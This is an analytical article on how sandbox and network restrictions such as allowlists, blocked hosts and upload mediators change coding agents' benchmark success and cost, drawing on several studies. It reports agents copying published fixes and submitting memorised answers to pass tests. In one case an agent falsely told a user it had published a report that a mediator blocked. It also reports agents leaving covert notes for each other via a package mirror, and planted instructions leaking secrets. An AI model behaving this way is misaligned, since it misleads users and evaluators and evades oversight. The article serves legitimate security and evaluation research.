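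The share of tasks affected, 39 out of 89, is a poor guide to ordinary work. Terminal-Bench's solutions were written for a machine with administrator rights and an open network, and many of its tasks involve installing unusual software. A team that mostly edits an existing web application, with its libraries already installed, would probably see far fewer broken solutions, while one that builds old scientific software from source might see more. Davidovich and colleagues tested only this benchmark and limit their conclusions to it.

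### Agents ran out of time more often

An agent that meets a restriction could give up at once, try other approaches until time runs out, or finish with something that doesn't work. The researchers sorted failed runs by how long they lasted. A failed run counted as a timeout if it used at least 95% of its time limit, as an early stop if it was among the shortest tenth of runs on its task, and otherwise as a wrong solution.

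| Policy (82 solvable tasks) | Solved | Timed out | Wrong solution | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| Ordinary user | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| Strict | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 2.7% |

Timeouts made up about 59% of the additional failures and wrong solutions about 37%. Early stops barely increased, so the agents rarely responded to restrictions by quitting quickly. Most of the drop in success already appeared under the ordinary-user policy, which left the network open.

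The label "wrong solution" covers outcomes that a user would view very differently. One agent might leave the task unfinished but explain that it couldn't install a package, so the user knows what needs fixing. Another might declare success and hand over a broken program. Both get the same label because the classification depends only on the verifier's result and the length of the run.

The type of failure also varied between agents. The four models in Terminus-2 had most of the additional timeouts. The models in Codex had almost none, and nearly all of their additional failures were wrong solutions. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re moved OpenAI models from Codex to Terminus-2 on the same benchmark, and success fell by up to 29.9 points. Giving the agents a larger budget for each task closed the gap, which suggests that Terminus-2 slows the models down but doesn't make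 them less capable. This probably explains the timeouts, since an agent that already needs most of its time has little left to work around a blocked host.

Some of the lost success might therefore return with longer time limits, at a higher cost. Terminal-Bench's developers have since relaxed the limit to eight hours for every task in version 4.0, and they report that the leading models now rarely or never reach it. Under the same restrictions, agents in that version would probably time out less often but run up larger bills. Companies face a similar choice when they decide how long an agent may work.

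A few failures were unrelated to the policies. Safety filters at OpenAI and Anthropic flagged requests in 98 of the 9,612 runs, often because a task involved computer security. This happened in 28 runs under the open policy and 29 under the strict one, so it can't explain the difference between the two. The Claude Fable 5 results also include answers from Claude Opus 4.8. When a filter flags a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's service passes the request to Opus 4.8, which answered 29.9% of them.

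### Workarounds can triple the cost

Three runs per task are too few to show how costs vary on a single task, so the researchers had Luna, in Codex, attempt each of two tasks 100 times under the open policy and 100 times under the strict one. They chose one task on which the strict policy hardly affected success and one on which it sharply reduced it, so the results don't show what happens on a typical task.

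In the first, compile-compcert, the agent has to build CompCert, a C compiler. This requires the proof assistant Coq and the programming language OCaml, which the reference solution gets from blocked servers and installs as root. Luna succeeded in 84% of runs under both policies, but the median cost of a run was 2.9 times as high under the restrictions.

In the second task, caffe-cifar-10, the agent has to build Caffe, an older program for training neural networks, and train it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The reference solution installs system-wide libraries and downloads the images from a blocked host. The median cost tripled, and the success rate fell from 90% to 29%. If the average cost also tripled, the cost per successful run rose about ninefold.

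The researchers read all 200 transcripts from the strict policy to find out what caused the added cost. In 97% of cases, it came from building a workaround. Luna stopped trying the blocked route, then compiled the missing tools from source code or looked for the data elsewhere. In the few very cheap runs, it stopped working soon after meeting a restriction.

Failed workarounds cost about as much as successful ones. The median failed run cost 0.96 times as much as the median successful run on the first task and 1.11 times as much on the second. A company therefore can't assume that failed attempts will be cheap, or use a run's cost to predict whether it will succeed.

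The image task was possible in the locked-down environment. The researchers' solution built Caffe inside the working folder and took the images from a copy on GitHub, which the allowlist permitted. Luna still failed in 71% of runs. A copy of the images on the agent's disk would at least have saved it from searching for them.

Luna's cost on these two tasks roughly tripled, but its total bill for the benchmark rose by only 16.0%, so averages across the benchmark understate the extra spending on these tasks just as they understate the lost success.

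### Measuring the security gained

Davidovich and colleagues measured only how much the agents lost under the restrictions. They planted no attacks, so we can't tell from their results whether the strict policy would have prevented any, or whether a milder policy would have worked as well. A loss of 7.4 points might be worthwhile for a bank but not for a student working on a hobby project, and judging that requires knowing how much safer the agent became.

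In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) turned individual security features on and off in six harnesses, all running the same model, GLM-5.2. Each task combined legitimate work with planted material meant to lead the agent into doing something harmful. Separate sets of checks measured how much of the legitimate work the agent completed and how many of the attacker's aims it fulfilled.

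Cutting off the network reduced the share of successful attack checks from 57.1% to 0.8% and the share of successful work checks from 90.9% to 66.4%, a loss of 24.5 points. The lost work was almost entirely work that needed the network. Of the 180 work checks that required a connection, the agents passed 163 with the network on and 2 with it off. Of the 480 checks of local code, they passed 437 with the network on and 436 with it off.

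These counts closely fit the formula for the average loss. The network checks made up 27% of the total and their pass rate fell by 89 points, while the rest were practically unaffected. The overall loss therefore depends on how many network checks the researchers included. They used only two network tasks, both built to need a connection, so 24.5 points is not an estimate of the loss in everyday coding. The more useful result is that agents did local work about as well without the network.

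The effect of file restrictions depended on how much they covered. A read-only mode, which stopped agents from making lasting changes, cut the share of successful work checks by 34.0 percentage points. It cut successful attacks by only 7.5 points, because few had succeeded without it. Restricting agents' writing to a working folder cut successful attacks by 48.1 points without reducing legitimate work, all of which could be done in that folder. In Boundary-Bench, by contrast, six tasks were impossible under the strict policy because their instructions required changes to protected locations.

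In one of the two network tasks, the agent must fix a project's list of dependencies and install them from a package registry. A planted script runs during the installation and sends data to the attacker. With the network off, Claude Code couldn't reach the registry, so the installation failed and the script never ran. The share of successful attack checks fell from 100% to 0%, and the share of successful work checks fell from 96% to 76%. An allowlist that included the registry but not the attacker's server would probably have let the installation finish and stopped the data from leaving.

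## When does a lower score not mean lost usefulness?

A block can lower an agent's score without making it less useful to users. The block may have stopped the agent from copying a published answer, or led it to do good work somewhere the verifier didn't check. Conversely, an agent that has lost a service it needs may still pass because it learned the answer in training.

### Copying the published fix

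Many coding benchmarks consist of real bugs that somebody has already fixed. To build a task for SWE-bench or one of its variants, researchers return a public repository to its state before the fix and give the agent the original bug report. Hidden tests check the agent's code. The real fix is still on GitHub, and sometimes in the git history that comes with the task. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes it as at most one web query away. In one run described there, Claude Code had to repair a Go package. Its first four tool calls after reading the bug report were web requests, and the fourth fetched the published fix.

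In 2026, Cursor, a company that makes a code editor and its own coding model, measured how common this is. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes an auditing agent that read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort on SWE-bench Pro, without seeing which had passed. Opus had found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word in 57% of the runs, and had extracted it from the repository's history in 9%. Of the successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix.

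Cursor then reran the tasks in a stricter setup. It replaced each repository's history with a single commit and used a proxy to block every host except an allowlist of package registries.

| Agent and benchmark | Standard setup | Strict setup | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max, SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | −14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's model), SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | −20.7 points |
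| Opus 4.8 Max, SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.16% | 82.03% | −9.1 points |
| Composer 2.5, SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.15% | 71.60% | −7.5 points |
| Opus 4.6 Max, SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.33% | 76.06% | −0.3 points |

Much of the score loss in the first two rows comes from answers that the agents had copied. A company's own unfixed bugs have no published answers to copy, so these rows overstate how much less useful a network block would make agents for fixing them.

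The drop also shows that Opus 4.8 often copied fixes it didn't need. If it could have solved none of the tasks on which it retrieved the answer, its score would have fallen to about 32%. Its score fell only to 73.0%, so it could solve most of those tasks on its own.

### How much honest work did the block prevent?

The last row of the table is the most informative for anyone planning a block. Opus 4.6 could reach only package registries, so it had no tunnels, paste sites or file-sharing hosts, but its score fell by less than one task in 300. This suggests that blocking the rest of the internet prevents very little honest work on such tasks.

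Cursor sealed the history at the same time, but that does little to weaken this particular result. The drop combines the effects of blocked lookups, missing history and refused honest requests. Unless one of these changes raised the score, none can have lowered it by more than the total drop. The larger drops for Opus 4.8 and Composer are harder to interpret, because some of the loss may have nothing to do with the network. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* that leaked history alone inflates scores on SWE-bench Pro by up to 6.9% for the models it affects.

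Chance is a more serious problem because success rates can vary by several points between identical runs, so a real loss of a point or two could easily go unnoticed. A loss of several points is unlikely, since Opus 4.6 also lost less than a point at a lower effort setting and on SWE-bench Pro.

The result is also weak evidence about other kinds of work, because agents rarely go outside the repository to fix bugs. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), agents could use the web on SWE-bench tasks, but web access made up less than 1% of their tool calls. *BeyondSWE* (2026) points out that most benchmarks of this type are built on the assumption that the repository contains the main information an agent needs. Because agents used the web so little, the average loss was bound to be small.

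Some bug reports link to pages and images that an agent can't open without web access. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) acknowledges this limitation but still disables web access because it considers leaked answers the greater problem. If such a link led to an error log on a paste site, a lower score from blocking that site would reflect a real loss of usefulness.

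Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, tried to separate honest web use from copying. They removed future commits from the history in every condition, then ran three models with the network on and off. They repeated the experiment with an instruction not to look up or recall existing solutions. Each model attempted the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual three times per condition.

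| Model | Ordinary prompt, network on → off | Lookup forbidden, network on → off |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.6% → 71.2% | 73.4% → 73.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% → 75.1% | 75.3% → 75.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6% → 76.9% | 76.9% → 79.0% |

Under the ordinary prompt, turning off the network lowered scores by 9.4 to 12.7 points. When the prompt forbade lookup, turning it off lowered two models' scores by 0.3 points and raised the third's by 2.1. The same block on the same tasks can therefore lower scores a lot or hardly at all, depending on whether the agents were copying.

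A weakness of this experiment is that the added instruction prohibited agents from seeking "external solutions, hints or information in any way", which could also discourage them from reading documentation. An agent that already avoids the web would lose nothing when access is blocked. Cursor's post mentions no such instruction, so the Opus 4.6 result is useful as separate evidence. A better instruction would forbid only looking up the published solution to the task.

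Ludwig and colleagues also used DeepSWE, a set of 113 original tasks on which agents rarely managed to copy a solution. Under the ordinary prompt, the three models scored 1.5 to 4.4 points lower without the network. Part of that drop may come from losing legitimate uses of the network, but each condition had only 339 runs. With lookup forbidden, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 5.0 points higher without the network, probably by chance, which suggests how much these scores can vary.

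Another approach is to test models on problems that nobody has solved. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) gave Qwen3.8-Max 82 open problems in the theoretical sciences, with and without web access. The model solved five either way, but it made substantial partial progress on 68 problems with the web and only 59 without it. These are research problems, not coding tasks, but a coding agent that loses web access could also make less progress on hard tasks while its success rate stays the same.

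### When copying is useful

Whether a lookup counts as cheating depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Under NIST's guidance on agent evaluations, a solution counts as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the agent broke no stated rule. A user may want something quite different. If an application crashes because of a bug in an open-source library that the library's developers fixed last week, the best thing an agent can do is find their fix.

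The same agent may also use public code in different ways. In *SWE-Journey* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol copied a complete published module to solve one task. In another, it consulted the public code of the plotting library Matplotlib while writing a new feature. A network block stops both. Consulting public code this way is ordinary engineering, but a benchmark that treated every visit to the original project as cheating would not count its loss as lost usefulness.

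Attempts to copy also make the proxy's log harder to interpret. When Ludwig and colleagues turned the network off and kept the ordinary prompt, their judges still found attempts to reach the original project online in 25% to 66% of runs on SWE-bench Multilingual. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) reports that most models searched for the answer even on private tasks with the history and network sealed, though Claude Opus 4.8 hardly did so. A proxy would log such requests as refusals. Counting them as false blocks, or as evidence that the tasks need the internet, would overstate how much usefulness is lost to the block.

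### A 2025 result about blocking one site

An older figure from question-answering research can also make the loss seem larger than it was, because it sounds like a drop in a model's overall score. In November 2025, NIST wrote that the company Scale AI had caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and that blocking Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and AI models, had lowered performance by about 15%.

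The original paper, *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), describes a much narrower effect. It tested three Perplexity search agents. On about 3% of questions, the agents found a copy of the benchmark with the answers on Hugging Face. The drop of about 15% applied only to those questions. Even if that means 15 percentage points, it would lower the overall score by less than half a percentage point (0.03 × 15 = 0.45).

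The 15% therefore measures how much leaked answers helped question-answering agents in 2025, and it can't be used to estimate what a coding agent loses without Hugging Face. Han and colleagues also turned off search completely, which lowered scores far more on two of their three benchmarks. On one, the score of Perplexity's most thorough agent roughly tripled when it could search. Much of the benefit of search remained when the agents could use only pages published before the benchmark, so it did not come only from copies of the test.

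The share of leaked questions depends on the benchmark. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that agents could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in one early medical benchmark.

### Good work in an unexpected place

A verifier often checks for a result in one place. If a restriction forces the agent to put the result elsewhere, the verifier may record a failure even though the work is good.

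A score can drop because the verifier doesn't check where the agent put its work. This happened in Boundary-Bench, the experiment that ran twelve agents under increasingly strict policies. In the task sqlite-with-gcov, the agent must compile the database program SQLite so that it records which lines of its code run, and make it available as a command. Under the strict policy, agents couldn't install SQLite in the usual system folder, so they made it available from their working folder. The verifier checked only the folders that are searched when the administrator's account runs a command, and all 36 runs failed.

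The agents had built SQLite in the folder named in the task's instructions. When Davidovich and colleagues repaired the verifier to accept the program there, the success rate under the policy rose from 0% to 80.6%, compared with 97.2% with open access. The policy therefore lowered the success rate on this task by 16.6 points, not the 97.2 points measured with the original verifier.

The researchers repaired five verifiers in this way. They allowed themselves to add places for a verifier to look, but not to weaken its other checks or change the task. Only one other task gained from the repairs, with its success rate rising from 0% to 19.4%. Together the two tasks added 36 successes to the 2,952 runs under the strict policy, which reduced the average loss on the 82 solvable tasks from 8.6 points to 7.4.

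Some of the remaining failures reflected real faults in the agents' work. In the statistics task where the proxy blocked requests to CRAN, the agents nearly always calculated the right estimates. But each agent specified the newly installed package's location only in its own script, so the verifier couldn't load the package in a fresh R session. A user starting a new session would have had the same problem.

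Blocking a paste site could cause the same kind of unfair failure if the verifier accepts only a paste link and the agent shares the log another way that suits the user just as well.

Verifiers can also be too lenient. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 17,861 training tasks whose tests could distinguish the original broken code from the official fix. On 5,351 of them, a plausible but wrong fix also passed. A lenient verifier can hide the loss from blocking a service, because an agent that does worse work without it may still pass.

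Using the same verifier in both conditions doesn't automatically cancel these errors. The original SQLite verifier was the same under every policy, but it caused errors mainly under the restricted policies, because they changed where the agents put their work.

### Passing from memory

An agent can pass a task it is unable to carry out if it has memorised the answer. In the Boundary-Bench task count-dataset-tokens, the agent must retrieve a dataset from Hugging Face and count its tokens. The strict policy blocked Hugging Face, so no agent could do this, but 13 runs still passed by submitting the expected number.

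In one of these runs, the proxy refused the request for the dataset, and the transcript shows no successful download or counting. The verifier checked only whether the right number was in the answer file. Davidovich and colleagues consider this consistent with the model having memorised the benchmark's answer, though the transcript isn't enough to prove where the number came from. In any case, the agent would not have helped a user with a new dataset.

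The 13 passes add 0.4 points to the average success rate across all 89 tasks, so the policy appears to reduce usefulness slightly less than it did. They distort the result for the task itself much more, since at least 36% of its runs appeared to do something the policy had made impossible.

Agents can remember code, not only numbers. On SWE-bench Multilingual under the ordinary prompt, Ludwig and colleagues' judges found that agents successfully reconstructed an existing fix from memory in 13% to 21% of runs with the network on and 23% to 34% with it off. Agents that can't copy a fix from the web apparently try harder to recall it. So even without the network, their scores are higher than they would be on unfamiliar bugs.

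These percentages are rough because it is hard to tell recall from reasoning. For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next without network access, human reviewers agreed with the judges in only 70% of cases about whether a shortcut had succeeded. The judges marked shortcuts as successful more often than the reviewers did.

### Designing a fairer comparison

The best protection against copied and memorised answers is to use tasks that have no public answers. Partly for this reason, Cursor builds its own benchmark, CursorBench, using private repositories. New tasks also work, provided nobody published their solutions before the model's training ended. For an experiment on file-sharing hosts, a researcher can generate a file of random numbers and upload it just before each run. An agent that reports the correct total must have obtained the file.

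Researchers should hide the git history from the agent both with and without the block. Otherwise, an agent that can't copy a fix from the web may copy it from the history, and the block will seem less harmful than it is. Cursor deletes the history before the agent starts and restores it only for scoring. SWE-bench's developers have since removed future commits from their task images, but older copies still contain them.

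Both scores also have to come from the same experiment. *XRepoSkill* (2026) ran SWE-bench Pro without history or network access and warns against comparing its results with scores from the official images, which had both. A company would make this mistake if it subtracted its own score, measured with sites blocked, from a published one.

Even with new tasks, a person or a model needs to read the transcripts, because telling agents not to cheat is not enough. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to rebuild existing programs and explicitly prohibited cheating. When the agents had open internet access, judges still flagged 20% to 36% of tasks for the three stronger models, mostly because the agents had looked up the source code. The judges also disagreed with one another on 40% to 57% of tasks for those models, so people should check a sample of the verdicts.

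When the audit flags runs as cheating, it is better to remove the leaky tasks from both conditions, under a rule set in advance, than to count those runs as failures or discard them. Counting them as failures would reduce Opus 4.8's open score on SWE-bench Pro from 87.1% to about 32%. Its score under the strict setup was 73.0%, so the block would appear to improve the agent by about 41 points. Discarding the flagged runs would leave the two conditions with different mixes of tasks, because most of those runs come from the open condition.

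Faulty verifiers also show up in the transcripts. Davidovich and colleagues reviewed the runs in which an agent had reached the stated goal but failed the test. They then repaired the verifier and applied the repaired version under every policy, keeping the original results so that others could check the effect of each change. The same review should cover suspicious passes. For the token-counting task, a verifier could also require a count for a newly made file, whose count no model could have memorised.

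## How much of the loss comes from tunnels, paste sites and file-sharing hosts?

Blocking tunnels and paste sites probably caused almost none of the loss in Boundary-Bench, because none of its tasks appears to need either. Blocking file-sharing hosts may have caused some of it, because the strict policy blocked Hugging Face, where anyone can upload models and datasets and share them by link, and three of the tasks needed files from it.

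These are inferences from a much broader set of restrictions, since no published experiment appears to have blocked only these three kinds of service. Zhu and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of network access, but they switched off the whole connection, so their agents also lost package registries.

### What the allowlist can have cost

The middle policy in Boundary-Bench, which took away administrator rights but left the network open, helps to narrow the answer. The strict policy added the allowlist, the protected folders and further limits on privileges, so the difference between the two is a rough ceiling on the cost of the allowlist. These are the totals for the 82 solvable tasks:

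| Policy | Success | Change from the row above | Cost of one pass by all twelve agents | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 72.5% | | $918 | |
| Ordinary user | 66.9% | −5.6 points | $986 | +7% |
| Strict | 65.1% | −1.8 points | $1,125 | +14% |

Together, the strict policy's additions lowered success by 1.8 points, about a quarter of the total loss. The allowlist is one of several additions, and it does more than block tunnels, paste sites and file-sharing hosts. If these averages were exact, blocking those three kinds of service would account for less than 1.8 points.

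By contrast, about two thirds of the extra spending came with the strict policy's additions. But three agents (Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5) accounted for $122 of the $140, and the median agent's bill rose by only about 4% in this last step.

Nearly all the failures the additions caused were timeouts, possibly because agents used up their time looking for another source of a blocked download.

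The figure of 1.8 points is uncertain. On the 82 tasks, eight of the twelve agents scored 2.1 to 5.7 points lower under the strict policy than under the ordinary-user policy, while the other four scored 1.3 to 3.3 points higher. Most of those gains are probably luck, though extra restrictions can occasionally help by steering an agent away from a bad approach. Treating the twelve differences as a sample gives a 95% interval from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 3.8, so the added restrictions may have caused no loss, or about twice the average loss.

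The loss attributed to blocked hosts also depends on the order of the policies, and would have been larger if the researchers had restricted the network first. Eleven of the 32 reference solutions that needed replacing both used a blocked host and needed administrator rights or a protected folder. On the CompCert task, for example, an agent without administrator rights already has to find another way to install its tools, and any resulting failure is counted under the ordinary-user policy. The strict policy, which also blocks the download servers, may then cause little further loss.

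However, some of the 1.8 points must come from tasks that the protected folders made harder, which has nothing to do with the network. Davidovich and colleagues therefore attribute the effect of the strict policy to the whole configuration rather than to any single restriction. A fourth policy, with administrator rights and only the network restricted, would isolate the effect of the network restrictions. Without it, 1.8 points is a reasonable upper limit on the loss from those restrictions only for agents that already work without administrator rights.

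### Which hosts the tasks needed

The individual tasks are more informative than the averages. The 36 reference solutions that needed the network used 30 domains in total, nine of which were on the allowlist. Davidovich and colleagues deliberately left out the other 21 to avoid tailoring the list to the benchmark. A company is in much the same position when it writes an allowlist before it knows what its agents will work on.

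Although 21 domains were missing, the network restriction alone made only one task impossible. This was count-dataset-tokens, the task that some runs passed by submitting a memorised number. It requires the exact metadata file of a Hugging Face dataset, which no permitted site had and an agent can't reconstruct from other information.

For the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, the researchers recorded why the original one failed. A blocked host was at least part of the reason for 17 of them, and the whole reason for six. Grouping the 17 by what they tried to reach gives this breakdown:

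| Blocked source | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Package archives and mirrors | 12 | Debian's servers, CRAN, the PyTorch package index |
| Model hosts | 2 | Hugging Face |
| Scientific databases | 1 | RCSB (protein structures) and FPbase (fluorescent proteins) |
| Other download sites | 2 | The CIFAR-10 images, the source code of the emulator QEMU |

None of the named hosts is a tunnel service or a paste site. The two hosts in the last row are unnamed, but people normally download the CIFAR-10 images from the University of Toronto and QEMU from the project's own website.

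Among the remaining tasks, fifty reference solutions worked under the strict policy, which permitted no tunnel services or dedicated paste sites, so they can't have depended on one. Six of the seven impossible tasks failed because of protected folders, and the seventh because of Hugging Face. Exposure to tunnels and paste sites in the average-loss formula is therefore about zero on this benchmark, so the average loss from blocking them is also about zero, even if an agent would do very badly on a task that needed one.

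The published results don't break down the refused requests by host, so agents might still have tried a few times to use a paste site they didn't need.

How much agents lose when file-sharing hosts are blocked depends on which sites the term covers. Hugging Face stores uploaded files and serves them by link, though few developers would put it in the same category as file.io. If a company blocked it as a file-sharing host, one of the 89 tasks would become impossible and two more would need a substitute source. The strict policy also left some large storage services open, including Amazon's S3 and Google's storage.googleapis.com, so Boundary-Bench can't show what agents would lose if a company blocked those as well.

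### Replacing a blocked download

Most of the blocked downloads had substitutes. The researchers' new solutions downloaded equivalent files from a permitted host in 14 of the 17 tasks and needed no download in the other three.

In the task mteb-retrieve, for example, the agent has to search texts with a small Chinese-language embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that a program can compare the texts. The original script tries to download the model's weights from Hugging Face, but the proxy blocks the download. The researchers found byte-for-byte copies of the weights on GitHub and put them in the folder where the software keeps its Hugging Face downloads. They then switched the software to offline mode and ran the script unchanged. Since the weights were identical, the script gave the same results as it would have with open access.

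Such a copy can be hard to find. On this task, agents ran into a restriction in every run with a complete record. They met 596 refusals in at most 36 runs, an average of more than 16 per run. Someone who knew about the copy on GitHub could have prevented most of these refusals by mentioning it in the instructions or saving the weights on the machine beforehand.

Substitutes were plentiful because these tasks use popular public files. The R package for one task was on a GitHub copy of CRAN, the protein structures for another were in an archive on S3, and the weights for a third were in an old S3 folder belonging to Hugging Face. But people often use file-sharing hosts for files that exist nowhere else, such as a colleague's crash dump or a customer's sample data. An agent that can't reach such a file can't do the task until someone supplies the file another way. The high rate of substitution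 in Boundary-Bench is therefore weak evidence of how much agents lose when file-sharing hosts are blocked.

### Many refusals, little lost work

Davidovich and colleagues counted 5,800 refused operations under the strict policy: 5,250 network requests, 392 attempts to use missing privileges and 158 attempts to write to protected folders. The large share of network requests doesn't by itself show that the network restriction did most of the damage. The counts cover only the 2,051 runs, out of 3,204, that had complete records, so the real totals are higher.

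The number of refusals is a poor guide to how much work an agent loses. The ordinary-user policy produced 482 refusals, all of them about privileges, and came with a loss of 5.6 points. The strict policy produced 12 times as many refusals but came with a further loss of only 1.8 points.

Repeated attempts explain much of the gap. The 5,250 network refusals occurred in only 500 runs, about a quarter of those with complete records, and one run had 171 of them. The researchers estimate that 62% of the refused requests went to a destination the agent had already been refused in the same run. That leaves about 2,000 first attempts, or roughly four destinations for each of the 500 runs. Refusals over privileges were spread much more evenly, averaging 1.4 in each of the 283 runs that had any.

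Many of the repeats were probably automatic, because package installers retry failed downloads on their own. The logs don't show whether the installer or the agent repeated a request. The researchers found no repeats after errors that look final, such as "read-only file system". A 403 from a proxy is just as final, but software often treats network errors as temporary. A clearer refusal might prevent some of the repeats, though the researchers didn't test this.

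The refusals were also concentrated in a few tasks. Five tasks accounted for 53% of them, while 48 of the 88 tasks with usable records had five or fewer refusals across all the agents' runs. The task with the most, build-pov-ray, had 693, but the agents would have failed it under the strict policy even if the proxy had granted every request, because they had to install a program in a protected folder.

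On the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, agents passed 66.2% of the runs without refusals and 46.7% of those with at least one. This doesn't prove that the refusals caused the failures, because harder tasks may lead to more refusals and more failures. The log also doesn't show when an agent foresees a restriction and never tests it.

### Benchmarks rarely ask for uploads

Boundary-Bench mostly measures the loss of downloads. The benchmark's original paper, *Terminal-Bench*, describes its tasks as inspired by problems from real workflows, but nearly all of them end with a result on the agent's own machine, such as a compiled program, an answer in a file or a repaired repository. A verifier can check these easily. If the task were to share a build log with a colleague, the verifier would have to check an outside website, which might change or disappear.

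For the same reason, the benchmark doesn't need tunnels. Several tasks require the agent to set up a server, such as a private package index or a website that updates when someone pushes to a git repository. The verifier runs in the same environment as the server, so it can connect directly. A developer testing payment webhooks on the same kind of server would need a tunnel.

Under an allowlist like the strict policy's, an agent with a GitHub login could still post the build log as a gist, since gist.github.com was permitted, and one with S3 credentials could upload an installer there. In both cases, the user might lose nothing when the company blocks paste sites and file-sharing hosts.

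*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) points out that restricting destinations doesn't prevent an agent from misusing a service it is allowed to reach. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents used a package mirror they had access to, which was meant for downloads, to leave notes for one another.

### What happens when a task requires an upload

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested uploads directly. In some of their tasks, a coding agent has to send a status report to an approved service, while others involve only local files. They ran two servers to stand in for an approved and an unapproved destination, and checked what each server received instead of relying on the security software's logs.

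They used a smaller set of four harmless tasks and a larger set of twelve, with two runs of each task in every setup. Separate tasks contained planted instructions. The table shows how many of the harmless runs succeeded:

| Setup | Smaller set | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox without network | 6 of 8 | 12 of 24 |
| Sandbox with a mediator | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
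| Sandbox with a mediator that checks for secrets | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |

Without a network, the agent failed every run that required an upload and completed every run that didn't. One of the four tasks in the smaller set needed an upload, as did half of those in the larger set. The overall losses of 25 and 50 percentage points therefore only reflect the share of upload tasks the researchers chose to include. The useful result is the 100-point drop on the upload tasks. In Boundary-Bench, an agent could often replace a blocked download with a copy from elsewhere, but in these tasks the report had to reach one particular service.

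In all 14 failed upload runs, the files on the agent's machine passed their checks, and the verifier detected the failure only because the delivery never reached the server. A benchmark that checked only those files would have missed the entire loss and given the sandboxed agent a perfect score on the harmless tasks.

The mediator is a program outside the sandbox that checks each of the agent's requests against a policy and sends approved ones on the agent's behalf, so the sandbox itself stays offline. The mediator restored all the harmless uploads, but it checked only where a request was going. Singh and Srinivasa note that authorizing a destination does not authorize the data sent there. When planted instructions led the agent to add a secret to its report, the mediator sometimes delivered the secret with the report.

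The same pattern appeared when the researchers replaced their own controls with two existing tools, SafeAgents, which examines an agent's proposed actions, and OpenShell, which provides a sandbox. With no restrictions, the agent completed all four harmless runs. It completed two of four in the offline sandbox and all four with a mediator. Both failures were on the task that needed an upload.

A mediator like this could post a log to a paste site or send a file to a file-sharing host. It couldn't replace a tunnel so easily, because it sends individual outgoing requests and a tunnel has to stay open for incoming ones. A company would need a different program to receive approved webhooks and pass them to the agent's machine.

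### What content checks cost harmless work

If the destination alone isn't enough, the mediator has to examine what the agent is sending. Singh and Srinivasa tried several checks, which ranged from blocking no harmless uploads to blocking all of them.

The mildest check blocked any request that contained a complete line from a file known to hold secrets. It did not prevent any harmless work in either set of tasks, as the last row of the table shows. It reduced the number of leaks, but some secrets still got through in the larger set because they no longer matched the original line.

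A stricter rule blocked all further web requests and shell commands once the agent had tried to open a listed sensitive file. A separate experiment with 72 runs found no leaks under this rule. However, the rule also blocked all five harmless web requests that the agent made after reading such a file, along with five shell commands, four of which only encoded a public file. In both runs of the harmless upload task, the agent used up its ten steps without finishing.

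Agents often have a good reason to open a sensitive file. A project may keep its settings and passwords in the same file, so an agent that needs a database address may have to read both. On projects like that, the rule would block almost every later upload, including those unrelated to the passwords.

The loss in this experiment showed up in the individual requests but not in the overall scores. Under the stricter of two scoring methods, the agent completed two of six harmless runs in every setup, including the one with no restrictions. The other four had already failed because of formatting mistakes, so the refusals couldn't lower the score any further.

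They also tried a list of permitted messages. The mediator accepted only four exact texts. This stopped the planted attacks but also blocked both harmless uploads, because the agent had written `\n`, a common notation for a line break, where the list required an actual line break. The project's README used the same notation, so the mistake was understandable.

After the mediator refused a message, the agent didn't try again and told the user that it had published the report. It did this all four times, in the two harmless runs and the two with planted instructions. A user would have had no reason to suspect that the report was missing, which could do more damage than the agent admitting it was stuck.

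The researchers then made the mediator accept several ways of writing a line break. Both harmless uploads succeeded, and both attacks still failed. The problem had been the rigid formatting rule, not the content checking itself. But the researchers designed the fix after seeing what went wrong, and they tested it in only four runs with a single fixed message. In an earlier attempt with the same limit on steps, one of the harmless runs ended before the agent tried to publish.

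A fixed message is also the easiest kind to approve, because the permitted text can be listed in advance. A build log is different every time and may run to thousands of lines, so the mediator would have to judge text it had never seen. These experiments don't show how often it would wrongly refuse a legitimate log.

Checks can also fail because of a simple technical limit. In the experiment with SafeAgents, the language model that ran the agent also judged, in separate calls, some of the agent's proposed actions. The judge received 18 actions and gave no usable verdict on 12, so the system refused those 12 by default. When the researchers replayed the same cases, all 12 failures recurred because the judge ran out of its allowance of 256 tokens. With 2,048 tokens, it reached a verdict in every case. All 12 failures occurred in runs with planted instructions, so no harmless run was affected,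 but the same fault in an ordinary session would block legitimate actions.

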